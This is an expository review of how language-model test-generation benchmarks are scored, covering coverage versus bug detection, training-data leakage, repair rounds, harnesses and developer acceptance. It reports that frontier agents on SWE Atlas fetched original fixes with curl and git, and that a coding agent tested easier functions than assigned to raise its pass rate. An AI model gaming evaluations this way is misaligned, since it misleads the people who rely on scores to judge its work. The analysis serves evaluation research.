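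The narrow range of suite sizes probably contributed as well. Most models averaged about ten tests per suite, whereas the suites of Inozemtseva and Holmes ranged from 3 tests to 3,000. Size is less able to confound the results when it varies so little. The old effect might well return in a benchmark that let one model write ten tests per method and another write 500.

### When the code already contains the bug

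Zhao and colleagues repeated the coverage analysis with the test suites written from buggy code. Coverage now correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison, including the one between models. They left out mutation scores, which don't apply to buggy code.

To detect a bug, a test has to trigger it and then reject the wrong answer. Coverage doesn't measure the second step, as the `StringUtils.equals` example showed.

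*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou et al., 2026) measures separately whether a test triggers a fault and whether it detects it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program's output differ from the correct program's, and detects the fault if its assertion also rejects the faulty output. Language models wrote both the programs and the tests. The researchers started with 73,785 faulty programs, removed those that almost any test would catch, and kept only the hardest fault for each task, which left 6,066.

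They then built small suites that reached the highest available statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. These suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only about 1% to 2%. So even when the inputs triggered a fault, the assertions almost always passed. Having a model write new assertions from the task description, without seeing the code, improved detection by only around 6.6% on average.

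Selecting hard faults keeps all of these rates low, and Hamidi and colleagues found that most mistakes in model-written code were easy to catch. But this selection doesn't explain the gap between triggering and detecting faults, since both rates are measured on the same faults. The gap supports the explanation that wrong assertions stop coverage from predicting bug detection on buggy code.

### How far to trust the correlations between models

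With only thirteen data points, the standard 95% confidence interval around the 0.861 correlation runs from roughly 0.59 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. Even that interval is somewhat too narrow, because two models appear twice and several others come from the same company. The data can't show that the raw mutation score, with a correlation of 0.863, predicts bug detection better than branch coverage does.

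The results also depend on how researchers average the scores. Suppose a suite covers both branches of one method and 49 of the 98 branches of another. The average of the two methods' coverage is 75%, but the suite covers only 51 of the 100 branches, or 51%. When Zhao and colleagues used totals, the correlation for branch coverage fell from 0.861 to 0.542 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation for the raw mutation score fell to 0.622, and the one for the normalized score fell to −0.077. With a fixed number of tests per suite, the correlation for total branch coverage was at most 0.353.

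It makes sense to prefer the average because it counts each method once, however long, as bug detection does, while a few very long methods can dominate the total. But Zhao and colleagues tried several scores and two ways of combining them, so the highest correlation is probably partly luck. They found similar results for branch coverage with 5 and 10 tests per suite, which is reassuring, but these results reuse tests from the same suites, so they are not independent confirmation.

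All the methods are in Java and come from one collection of bugs, and all the tests come from one prompt that shows the model the code. The relationship between the scores and bug detection may differ for Python, or for models that work from a specification. It may also weaken as models improve, because if every model covers nearly all the branches, the remaining differences in coverage are too small to explain differences in the bugs their tests catch.

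### Reading a leaderboard

Average branch coverage is a defensible score for a leaderboard that ranks models on regression tests for correct code, though it won't put every pair of models in the right order. Its Kendall correlation with bug detection was 0.761, so the two measures ranked about 69 of the 78 pairs of settings in the same order and about nine in opposite orders. For statement coverage, roughly 20 pairs were reversed. A coverage lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a model's tests catch more bugs.

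TestEval gives the model correct programs, so it resembles the favourable case. The large differences it finds between weak and strong models probably reflect differences in how well they catch regressions, though nobody has checked this with real bugs in its programs.

The raw mutation score ranked the settings about as well as branch coverage did, but it takes far more computation. However, a model can't raise its mutation score by executing code without checking the results, which matters if companies start to train or prompt their models for the leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues measured models with an ordinary prompt, and they note that it is unclear when techniques designed to raise coverage or mutation scores also catch more bugs.

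If the goal is to find bugs already in the code, neither coverage nor mutation scores can replace running the tests on buggy and repaired versions.

### Choosing between two suites

Choosing between two test suites for the same program is a different problem from ranking models. If one suite has 90% branch coverage and the other has 85%, the correlation of 0.861 doesn't justify choosing the first, because it describes averages over hundreds of methods. If the first suite also has three times as many tests, its higher coverage may come only from its size.

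Mutation scores are more helpful if the suites being compared are about the same size and the code is correct. The results of Papadakis and colleagues are a reason to prefer a suite whose score is among the highest attainable, but they are little reason to prefer a suite that scores 60% over one that scores 55%.

Looking at what each suite misses is more useful. Shi and colleagues did this for tests written by four newer models, including GPT-5.4. They deleted the contents of individual blocks of code and checked whether the tests failed. For catch blocks, which handle errors in Java programs, the average score was 0.100 out of 1. The tests also tried a null (missing) value for only 34.8% of the arguments that could take one. The developer may well prefer the suite with 85% coverage to the one with 90% if only the first tests what happens when a payment fails.

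The developer could also merge the suites and remove the redundant tests. Chen and colleagues found that suites reduced to the tests needed to kill the same mutants mostly still caught the bug, while suites reduced to the tests needed for the same coverage often no longer did. But if the code may already be wrong, the developer first has to check the assertions against what the program is supposed to do.

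## What else moves a test score: leaked tests, repair rounds and harnesses

A high score doesn't always mean a model is good at testing. The model may have seen the project's own tests in training, or the harness may have let it correct its mistakes. Differences like these can change a score more than switching to a better model does.

### Tests the model may have seen in training

Most benchmarks take their code from public repositories, where developers usually publish the tests along with the code. A model trained on both may reproduce a test from memory. Researchers use the term contamination for the presence of benchmark answers in training data. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) mentions that contamination may affect Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs used in several of the studies above.

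Huang and colleagues tried to measure the effect with UnLeakedTestBench (ULT), the set of 3,909 real functions on which models did so much worse than on TestEval. ULT is one of two benchmarks they built in 2025 from The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code.

1. They kept Python functions that met TestEval's complexity threshold and didn't depend on other code from their project.
2. They checked that each function ran on at least three inputs, and had GPT-4o repair those that didn't.
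3. They searched The Stack v2 for tests of each function by name. For a function called `parse_date`, they looked for `def test_parse_date` or `assert parse_date`.
4. Functions with no match went into ULT. The paired benchmark, PreLeakedTestBench (PLT), has 18,169 functions, made up of all of ULT and 14,260 functions whose tests turned up in the search.

Both sets passed the same filters, so if models do better on PLT, memory is a possible reason. These are the averages for 12 models with five tests per function:

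| Measure | ULT | PLT | TestEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tests | 12.57% | 44.45% | 51.93% |
| Line coverage | 45.10% | 55.13% | 92.18% |
| Branch coverage | 30.22% | 40.07% | 82.04% |
| Mutation score | 40.21% | 50.80% | 49.69% |

(The paper's abstract conflicts with its tables here too. It gives ULT's accuracy as 41.32%, which in the tables is one model's line coverage.)

The table understates the gap because PLT includes all of ULT. Given the averages, the tests written for the 14,260 functions with public tests must reach about 43% branch coverage, and about 53% of them must be correct. Branch coverage is therefore 13 points higher for these functions than on ULT, and the share of correct tests is four times as high.

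The sets probably differ in more than leaked tests, so Huang and colleagues go too far in attributing the gap to memory on the grounds that nothing else differs. Developers chose which functions to test, and those functions are probably easier to call and have more predictable results. The gap remains between functions of similar complexity, but complexity doesn't measure how easy a function is to call. The search by name also produces false matches, since a function called `parse` will match a test of some other project's `parse`. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with the tests and one without.

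The mutation scores are also unreliable. To save computation, Huang and colleagues measured them on ULT plus a sample of only 1,000 functions with public tests. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first tests scored 16.60% on ULT and 46.06% on the two sets combined. For both figures to be right, the 1,000 sampled functions would have to average an impossible 161%.

The exact effect of leakage is uncertain, but it doesn't explain most of the gap in branch coverage between ULT and TestEval. Coverage is 52 points lower on ULT, and even functions with public tests are about 39 points below TestEval. Real functions take inputs that are harder to infer than those of LeetCode problems, and models' memory of published LeetCode solutions may also account for part of the gap.

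Another way to look for contamination is to measure perplexity, or how uncertain a model is about each successive piece of a text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had four equally likely options. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) computed the perplexity of the existing tests in the projects they used. For the model Yi-Coder-9B, it ranged from 3.76 for Go to 26.94 for Ruby, and they concluded that the risk of leakage was low. That is reasonable for Ruby, but the tests in Go, Julia and PHP all had lower perplexity than those in TestGenEval (5.44). Low perplexity doesn't prove leakage, though, because a model can find ordinary code predictable without having seen it before.

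### Agents that look up the answer

Coding agents can also find a published answer while they work on a task. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* benchmark includes tasks in which an agent must write tests missing from a real open-source project. In July 2026, Scale Labs reported that frontier models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started to look up the fixes in the original projects. The models used `curl`, which downloads files from the internet, and `git`, which retrieves earlier and later versions of a project. When the local history didn't help, they sometimes read the source files of installed packages.

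Using code written after a model's training ended protects against contamination, but an agent can still look up the tests online if they have been published. Scale Labs updated the dataset to prevent lookups but didn't give details of the changes or estimate how much lookups had raised earlier scores.

In the same update, Scale Labs raised the step limit for newer models in its standard harness from 250 to 500. A newer model may therefore score higher partly because it had more time to explore. The harness can matter too. GPT-5.4 scored 44.36% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and 40.00% in the standard one, although each score has a margin of error of about six points.

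Refusals also lower scores. Fable 5 refused unusually many of the tasks because they triggered its security filters, and Scale Labs scored each refusal as 0. This is fair if the score is meant to show what a user would get, but it makes the score a poor measure of how well the model writes tests when it does answer.

### Repairing the tests before scoring them

A single wrong line can reduce a whole test suite's score to zero. If a test file imports a module that doesn't exist, Python stops before it runs any of the tests.

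Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MultiFileTest*, measured how much such mistakes matter. Their benchmark has 60 small projects, 20 each in Python, Java and JavaScript, with between 2 and 15 files and fewer than 1,600 lines of code. A model receives a whole project and writes tests for all of it. They scored the tests in three conditions:

- as the model wrote them;
- after researchers had fixed errors that stopped the suite from running, and single mistakes that made many tests fail, such as a missing import;
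- after the model had seen the error messages and rewritten its original suite once.

The researchers left the assertions and the logic of the tests alone, and changed an average of only two to six lines per project. These are some of the results for line coverage in Java:

| Model | As written | Fixed by hand | Fixed by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47% | 60% | 39% |
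| OpenAI o1 | 44% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15% | 40% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14% | 54% | 29% |
| CodeQwen1.5 | 0% | 42% | 0% |

None of the Java test suites from CodeQwen1.5, a small open model, compiled. With a few lines fixed by hand, they covered slightly more code than GPT-4 Turbo's. OpenAI o1 moved from third place to first after the fixes. The original scores mostly reflect whether a model got the imports and other formalities right, so the hand-fixed scores are better evidence of how well it chose what to test.

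Which of the two matters more depends on how the tests will be used. A developer can correct an import in a minute, but an automated system that runs the tests without supervision can't.

Models were less reliable than the researchers at repairing model-written tests. The models had to rewrite the whole suite, so they could break parts that had worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coverage fell from 47% to 39% in Java, though it rose from 51% to 67% in Python. In JavaScript, o1 wrote about half as many tests the second time, and its coverage fell from 87% to 47%.

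More recent models can gain a lot from repair. Le Quang and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, one round of repair using compiler and test errors. The share of its Go test suites that passed rose from 25.9% to 52.4%. GPT-5.2, the best of the three models tested on Go with what appears to be the same kind of prompt, reached 37.7% without repair. A leaderboard that allowed repair only for GPT-OSS-120B would rank it above GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 scores higher when neither model gets repair.

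Repair also takes time. According to *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, a tool called ChatTester needed about 15 seconds to write a test and 30 seconds for each round of refinement, averaging 99 seconds per test in total. The experiment by Charoosaei and colleagues suggests that repair can also remove tests that found a bug.

### Tests that have to run inside a project

XRepoTest, the benchmark by Le Quang and colleagues, has 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. The harness inserts the generated tests into the project and runs them with the project's usual tools. A suite passes only if every test in it passes.

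In the standard setting, the model is given only the function and the signature of its class from the project. None of the 14 models had a suite pass rate above 27% in any language, and the best result in Rust was 12.78%, by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Models had much higher pass rates and coverage on McEval, a benchmark of stand-alone functions, but the functions differ as well as the setting, so the gap can't be attributed to the setting alone.

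When the prompt included the whole source file, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the same functions rose from 12.78% to 21.16% in Rust and from 23.65% to 34.14% in Go. Without the file, nearly half of the Rust suites failed because they used functions or types that didn't exist or used real ones incorrectly. A model that isn't given the rest of the project has to guess many function and type names, so a low score in the standard setting only partly reflects poor testing.

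More context did not always help. GPT-5.2's pass rate in Ruby fell from 25.78% to 13.04% when it was given the whole file, although its line coverage rose from 7.80% to 18.35%. The original pass rate is less impressive given the 7.80% coverage, because many of the passing suites must have executed little or none of the function.

### Does the test call the function it is meant to test?

Le Quang and colleagues devised the invocation rate to detect tests aimed at the wrong code:

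invocation rate = (suites that call the function under test directly) / (all generated suites)

In one example, a model had to test `doSort`, a Go function that helps sort a list. It wrote a test named `TestDoSort`, but the test called `Circle`, a different function that uses `doSort`. Coverage counts the lines of `doSort` as executed, even though the test never checks what `doSort` itself returns. The suite gets no credit under the invocation rate because it never calls `doSort` directly. Across the benchmark, 9.7% of passing suites, and 28.3% of those in Rust, made no direct call to the function they were meant to test.

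The measure was most useful for evaluating agents. Le Quang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with full access to each project and compared it with the same model answering a single prompt. They chose a mix of functions that had been easy and hard for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the single-prompt scores are higher than those on the full benchmark.

| Language | Method | Suites that pass | Line coverage | Invocation rate |
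|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Single prompt | 42.6% | 54.0% | 100.0% |
| Go | Agent | 98.4% | 69.9% | 98.4% |
| PHP | Single prompt | 48.3% | 50.4% | 98.9% |
| PHP | Agent | 59.8% | 17.1% | 27.6% |
| Julia | Single prompt | 45.5% | 46.3% | 98.2% |
| Julia | Agent | 72.7% | 38.8% | 100.0% |

In Go, the agent was much better on the measures that had room to improve. In PHP, its pass rate was higher largely because it tested easier functions than the ones it was assigned. The agent would seem to have improved the tests in both languages if we looked only at the pass rate.

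The invocation rate can also be misleading, because it is based on whether the function's name appears in the test. In Julia, several functions can share a name, and the type of the input determines which one runs. One of the agent's tests was meant to check how a program steps backwards through a queue. It called a function with the right name but gave it an ordinary queue, so Julia ran the version that steps forwards. The test passed and counted as a direct call, but it executed none of the 13 lines it was supposed to test.

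The invocation rate can also be too strict a measure. Developers often test an internal function through the public function that uses it, so they can reorganize the internals later without rewriting the tests. A low rate is therefore a reason to read the tests, but it doesn't prove they are bad.

### Keeping existing tests up to date

Developers spend part of their testing time on tests that already exist. Bruches, Alperovich and colleagues (2026), in *TAM-Eval*, cover this work with 1,539 tasks from 192 projects in Python, Java and Go. The model receives a source file and its test file, and has to rewrite the test file so that it tests the code better. There are three kinds of task:

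- **Creation:** the test file is empty or incomplete.
- **Repair:** the test file has deliberate defects, such as missing imports or deleted assertions.
- **Updating:** the test file is an older version from the project's history, while the source file is current.

A model gets up to three attempts and sees the error messages after each failure. GPT-5 did best, with a pass rate of 30.7% on the first attempt and 42.4% after three. By then it had raised line coverage by an average of 20.8 points and the mutation score by 11.7. The mutation score was hardest to improve on updating tasks.

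The average improvement depends heavily on the mix of tasks. A model that starts with an empty test file and reaches 60% coverage gains 60 points, but one that starts with a file at 90% coverage can gain at most 10. If a model restores a deleted assertion, only the mutation score can show the improvement.

GPT-5's pass rate was 67.8% in Go, 29.3% in Java and 20.4% in Python. Bruches and colleagues suggest that Go's concise syntax and strict types make it easier for models. That may be part of the reason, but the projects also differ between languages. Go was no easier than PHP for the best models on XRepoTest, so results from one benchmark are not enough to rank languages by difficulty.

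To limit contamination, Bruches and colleagues chose source files with recent changes, from 2025 or later for most languages. This is weak protection, because most of the code in a file edited in 2025 may be years old, and so may its tests.

### Flaky tests and the number of tests

A test is flaky if its result varies on unchanged code. SWT-Bench dropped some of its tasks because they had unreliable tests of this kind. Flakiness can lower a pass rate, and can raise a mutation score if a test fails on a mutant by chance.

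TAM-Eval's harness ran each of the developers' original tests twice and kept only those that passed both times. This removes very flaky tests but few of the others. A test that fails at random one time in ten will pass both runs 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The filter also doesn't catch flaky tests that the model writes, because it checks only the developers' tests.

Letting a model write more tests can raise its coverage but lower its score on metrics that require every test to pass. On ULT, going from one test to five raised average branch coverage from 17.48% to 30.22%. But if each test is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a suite of five passes 77% of the time (0.95⁵) and a suite of 20 only 36%.

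The limit on tests per function also changes how large the effect of leaked tests appears. Branch coverage on ULT and PLT differed by less than three points with one test per function and by almost ten points with five.

Extra tests can also be redundant. On MultiFileTest's Python projects, o1 wrote an average of 36 tests and covered 56% of the lines, while GPT-5 Mini covered 51% with 13 tests. Wang, Xia and colleagues also measured the coverage that each test provides and no other test does, and the total was more than twice as high for GPT-5 Mini. A developer who has to read and maintain the tests might well prefer the smaller suite.

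### What to report with a score

Suppose one company reports 60% branch coverage for its model on real Python code, and another reports 50%. To compare them, a reader needs to know the following about both results:

- the version of the benchmark, the dates of its code and tests, and when the model's training data ended;
- whether the model could use the internet or the project's history;
- what the prompt contained, from the function alone to the whole project;
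- the harness, its step limit, the number of attempts and repair rounds, and whether a person fixed anything;
- how many tests the model wrote, how many ran and how many passed;
- whether crashes and refusals count as zero, and whether one failing test fails the whole suite;
- how often the harness repeated the tests to detect flaky ones;
- the margin of error and the cost.

If the two results differ in several of these ways, the 10-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better, and the only good way to compare the models is to run both in the same harness.

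## How developers judge generated tests

A test can pass on correct code, catch a fault and still be one that no developer wants to keep. Somebody has to read it, find a place for it and work out what went wrong when it fails two years later. Here are two tests for the cinema's `ticket_price` function:

```python
def test0():
    var0 = ticket_price(-1723, 0.5)
    assert var0 == 0.25

def test_child_pays_half():
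    assert ticket_price(8, 10) == 5
```

Both tests take the same branch, and both would fail if somebody removed the discount. Only the second has a name that states the rule it checks. The first uses a negative age, so if the cinema later changes the function to reject negative ages, the test will break and somebody will have to repair or delete it.

Developers also care about things that coverage and mutation scores don't measure: whether a test checks something that matters to them, whether it is in the file where colleagues would look for it, and whether it follows the project's conventions.

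### What engineers at Meta accepted

Some of the best field evidence comes from Meta, where engineers reviewed hundreds of generated tests as they would a colleague's code. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes TestGen-LLM, a tool that adds tests to existing test files for Android apps. The tool keeps only tests that compile, pass five times in a row and cover at least one line that the existing tests miss.

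Meta tried the tool at three "test-a-thons", events for which engineers set aside time to improve tests:

| Test-a-thon | Submitted | Accepted | Refused or abandoned | Withdrawn or not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, November 2023 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Instagram, December 2023 | 42 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Facebook, December 2023 | 280 | 144 | 64 | 72 |

Alshahwan and colleagues report that engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed and 58% of all the tests submitted. The Facebook trial is probably the most realistic of the three trials, because the tests went straight to engineers who had no special preparation, whereas at Instagram in December two of the paper's authors looked through the tests first. The Facebook engineers accepted 69% of the tests they reviewed.

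Only about 4% of the tool's attempts to write a test passed all three filters, so the acceptance rate doesn't indicate how engineers would judge a model's unfiltered output.

Engineers at Instagram rejected five tests. Two had no assertion, two checked several things at once, and one tested a trivial method that only returns a stored value. In one of the tests without an assertion, the model had left a note to add one later. That test still raised coverage, so it is an actual example of the loophole that Jain and colleagues warned about.

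The size of the coverage gain seems to have mattered less. In November, the median test covered only 2.5 additional lines, and six of the 17 tests covered just one. Engineers accepted nearly all of them, and a manual check showed that each covered a genuine corner case, such as an empty list.

Developers also liked that the generated tests matched the existing ones. Some teams at Meta have written their own assertion functions, and the generated tests used them and followed local conventions for names and comments. But a model can also copy outdated practices if they are still common in the code.

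### Accepted tests that add no coverage

Meta's next tool, ACH, looks for tests that catch specific kinds of fault. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, used it to guard against privacy bugs.

1. A language model reads about an earlier privacy bug and plants a similar fault in another part of the code.
2. The harness checks that the existing tests don't catch the fault.
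3. The model judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original code. If so, the tool drops it.
4. The model writes a test that should pass on the original code and fail on the mutant, and the harness confirms that it does.

The tool produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes. Of these, 277 (49%) added no line coverage, so TestGen-LLM's filter would have discarded them even though each caught a fault that every existing test missed.

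In December 2024, 12 engineers from WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of ACH's tests and accepted 140, again 73%. They also scored 175 of the tests for relevance to privacy, judging 36% possibly or definitely related and 37% definitely unrelated. They evidently accepted many tests for reasons other than privacy.

According to their comments, engineers tended to accept a test if it covered new, non-trivial code, or if it checked a tricky case, such as a special value, even if it added no coverage. They tended to reject tests that added no coverage or covered only trivial code. They also rejected some for style, such as using an outdated programming interface.

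Foster and colleagues don't report how many of the accepted tests added no coverage, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. Across all of ACH's tests, 43% of those for Messenger and 36% of those for WhatsApp added none. If the 191 reviewed tests were typical, about 75 of them added no coverage. Engineers rejected only 51 tests, so they would have accepted at least about 24 of those 75.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), a later paper about Meta's work, reports that engineers were more likely to accept an irrelevant test if it improved coverage.

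Messenger's engineers accepted 90% of the tests and WhatsApp's about 55%, although WhatsApp's engineers rated slightly more of theirs as relevant to privacy. Foster and colleagues suggest that the teams have different cultures. Because the gap is so large, acceptance rates from different teams can't be used to compare two tools, and the matching 73% for TestGen-LLM and ACH is not good evidence that engineers like their tests equally well.

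A team that accepts a test also has to maintain it. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes a system that avoids much of this work by generating tests for one risky code change just before the change goes live. If a test fails, automatic checks assess whether it has found a real problem, which reduces the number of cases that people have to review by 70%. The engineer usually just confirms whether the change in behaviour was intended. Engineers need to read such a test only if it has found something unexpected, so readability and placement matter much less.

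### Readability and test smells

EvoSuite often produces tests like `test0` above. According to the literature review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing*, such tools are good at coverage, but developers often find their tests hard to understand and maintain.

Language models can make these tests easier to read without changing what they execute. *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024) uses a model to rename the variables and test methods in EvoSuite's tests. Renaming doesn't change coverage, so coverage can't measure how much clearer the tests are. In a study with developers, the researchers paired EvoSuite's tests with human-written ones that covered the same statements and branches as closely as possible. This makes it unlikely that differences in coverage explain the ratings.

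In *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026), ten people with three to five years of Java experience rated 400 tests without knowing which tool had written them. The tests came from EvoSuite and three tools that use language models, including the paper's own, TestAgent. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Criterion | TestAgent | ChatUniTest | HITS | EvoSuite |
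|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 2.70 | 2.55 | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| Layout | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.45 | 2.27 |
| Assertions | 2.95 | 2.76 | 2.49 | 2.07 |
| Ease of adoption | 2.71 | 2.65 | 2.33 | 2.05 |

All three language-model tools beat EvoSuite on every criterion, and the difference was largest for naming. The paper claims that TestAgent consistently scored highest, but ChatUniTest did better on layout. The ratings cover only methods for which all four tools produced a working test, so they don't penalize a tool for often failing on difficult methods, even though a developer would notice those failures.

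Ratings like these take people a lot of time, so researchers have tried to partly automate them. *An LLM-based Readability Measurement for Unit Tests' Context-aware Inputs* (2024) introduces C3, which uses a language model to infer from the code what sensible inputs look like. For a function that takes an email address, "anna@example.com" is easier to understand than "q7$x". Tests by language models also scored better on this measure than those from EvoSuite and Randoop, another older generator. But C3 assesses only inputs, so it wouldn't detect a misleading test name.

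Another approach is to count test smells, which Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues define as design flaws that make tests harder to read and maintain. Common smells include unexplained numbers and a series of assertions with no messages, which makes it hard to see which assertion failed.

In *Prompt engineering in LLMs for automated unit test generation*, Ouédraogo, Kaboré and colleagues (2026) studied readability and test smells in 216,300 tests written by GPT-4 and other older models. They concluded that models can help produce readable and maintainable tests, but that the tests need automated checks before anyone can rely on them.

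A test smell only indicates a possible problem. For example, a strict detector could flag the assertion `ticket_price(8, 10) == 5` because it contains three unexplained numbers, but most developers would understand it immediately from the name of the test.

### Do generated tests help people find bugs?

A developer may like a test that never helps anyone find a bug. In controlled experiments, researchers therefore give people a program with bugs and count how many they find.

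*Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with 97 people in total. Each participant wrote tests for one or two Java classes, either by hand or with EvoSuite. Each class contained five planted faults. EvoSuite raised code coverage by up to 300%, but the people who used it found no more faults than those who worked by hand.

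EvoSuite's assertions help explain this result. They record the program's current output, so the tester can find a bug only by noticing that an expected value is wrong. Participants seemed to spend most of their time working out what the generated tests did.

A later experiment with language models had a better result. Ramler, Straubinger and colleagues (2025), in *Unit Testing Past vs. Present*, gave master's students 60 minutes to find defects in a Java library with 37 planted faults, using any language model they liked. They compared the results with those of 48 students who had done the same task by hand more than ten years earlier. These are the averages per person:

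| Measure | With language models (30 people) | By hand (48 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 59.3 | 27.1 |
| Branch coverage | 26% | 16% |
| Defects found | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| False positives | 5.1 | 2.7 |

The students with language models wrote more than twice as many tests as those without, but found slightly fewer defects per test (0.11, compared with 0.14). Some tests were false positives, which fail even on the version without planted faults because the test itself is wrong. These made up about 9% of the tests written with models and 10% of those written by hand. The models therefore seem to have helped mainly by making the students faster.

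Comparing groups from different decades is risky, since courses and tools have changed. Three of the 34 students in the newer group withheld their results, perhaps because they had done badly. Their missing results can't explain the whole difference, though, as the average would still have been about 5.9 defects even if all three had found none.

The students also had the library's documentation, which EvoSuite lacks. They received the compiled library but not its source code, so a model had to get its expected values from the documentation or its general knowledge and couldn't copy faults from the code. Huang and colleagues found that models expose more faults when they work from a description than when they also see faulty code, so the benefit might be smaller for developers who paste their own code into a chatbot.

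The library was also unusually similar to code in the models' training data, because it closely resembles Java's standard collection classes. One student's 31 tests covered none of the library because they tested Java's own classes instead. Models may help less with a program that resembles nothing in their training data.

### Do higher scores mean better ratings?

Benchmark designers would benefit from knowing whether tests with higher coverage or mutation scores also get better ratings from developers. None of the studies above correlates these scores with developer ratings of the same tests, and possibly no published study does.

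Some researchers assume that tests that score well on automatic metrics are useful. In *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict, without running a test, whether it works and whether it raises coverage or the mutation score. They treat any working test that raises either score as "well-written and useful".

The results from Meta are evidence against this definition. Every test that TestGen-LLM submitted worked and raised coverage, yet engineers rejected or abandoned 26% of those they reviewed. However, engineers' comments about ACH suggest that new coverage made acceptance more likely. Coverage is probably related to how developers judge tests, but nobody has established how closely.

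### SWE Atlas: a checklist written by experts

Having developers review every test in a benchmark would be slow and expensive. In the Test Writing part of SWE Atlas, Scale Labs instead has experts list in advance what a good answer must contain, and a language model checks each answer against the list.

The benchmark has 90 tasks from 11 open-source projects written in Go, Python, C and TypeScript. In 41 tasks, the agent writes unit tests. In 44, it writes integration tests, which check that several parts of a program work together. In the other five, it writes acceptance tests of the whole application.

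One task concerns paperless-ng, a program for managing scanned documents. The agent has to write five tests of the program's export function, including one that checks that a second export skips unchanged files but copies a file again if its timestamp has changed. The agent has to explore the project to find the relevant code, and it must also submit a manifest listing every test it added.

An answer has to pass three checks.

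1. **Manifest:** an LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, checks that the list matches the tests the agent actually added.
2. **Mutation:** the harness runs the listed tests on the working program, where all of them must pass. It then replaces the body of each relevant function with a stub, a placeholder that does none of the work, and every listed test must fail.
3. **Rubric:** the judge marks each of the experts' criteria as met or not met, and the answer must meet all the mandatory ones.

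Rubrics have an average of 17.1 criteria, in four groups. The examples below come from the paperless-ng task:

| Group | Example of a criterion | Counts toward the score |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Tests that a changed timestamp causes a file to be copied again | Yes |
| Placement | Puts the test in the existing file of exporter tests | No |
| Project conventions | Uses the project's usual testing framework | No |
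| Local conventions | Uses the existing helper function for exports | No |

Three experts reviewed each task, and Scale Labs removed any criterion that at least two of them considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. It chose Opus 4.5 as the judge after comparing three models' grades with human grades.

Agents can satisfy the rubric in many different ways. When Scale Labs compared successful answers by Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 with the experts' solutions, the added lines were only about 10% similar. These answers would have scored much lower if they had been graded on resemblance to the experts' tests.

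### What the mutation check misses

In another task, the agent has to test a function that processes incoming email. The stub always returns 0, meaning it processed no messages. GPT-5.4 wrote a test in which all the messages had already been read, and asserted that the function returned 0 and left the mailbox unchanged. The stub does both, so the test passed when it should have failed.

Scale Labs gives an example of a weak test, which checks that an email program leaves old messages alone. The test can't detect that the function is missing, but leaving old messages alone is correct behavior, and the test would catch a version that processed them twice. Scale Labs complains that agents rarely test what a program should *not* do, but its mutation check discourages such tests. A test that checks that nothing happens will usually pass on a stub that does nothing, and one such test fails the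 whole task.

An agent could avoid the problem by checking a new message and an old one in the same test, but engineers at Instagram rejected two tests for checking several things at once.

Other stubs raise an error instead of returning a value. Any test that calls such a function fails, whatever it asserts, so the check then shows little more than that the test reaches the right code. Scale Labs acknowledges that the check is coarse. All eight models in one analysis passed the mutation check more often than the rubric, typically by 10 to 15 points.

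### Placement and conventions don't count

Scale Labs reports the criteria for placement and conventions separately from the main score. These are the pass rates for four of the eight models, all in the same simple harness:

| Model | Comprehensiveness | Placement | Project conventions | Local conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 62% | 56% | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 70% | 79% | 64% |
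| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 77% | 82% | 58% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33% | 73% | 78% | 60% |

MiniMax M2.5 wrote the least comprehensive tests of the eight models but put them in the right place more often than Opus 4.7 did. Claude models tended to create new files. In one task, Opus 4.6 created `test_add_header.py` for a test that belonged in the existing `test_email_utils.py`. Most models followed project-wide conventions well but were worse at using helper functions already available in a particular file.

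Leaving these criteria out of the score is reasonable, because a developer can move a test to another file in a minute, while a missing test may take much longer to write. Conventions are also partly a matter of taste, as the difference between the teams at Meta suggests. But engineers there rejected some tests for their style, so an answer that passes all three of SWE Atlas's checks may still need changes before a project would accept it. Nobody seems to have asked the projects' own developers whether they would accept the successful answers.

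### The leaderboard in November 2026

The main score is the share of tasks in which an answer passes all three checks, averaged over three attempts at each task. When Scale Labs published its paper in May 2026, the best score was 44.36%. These are some of the 24 entries on Scale Labs' leaderboard as of November:

| Model | Harness | Tasks solved | Marked for refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 67.04% ± 5.33 | Yes |
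| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 62.22% ± 5.58 | No |
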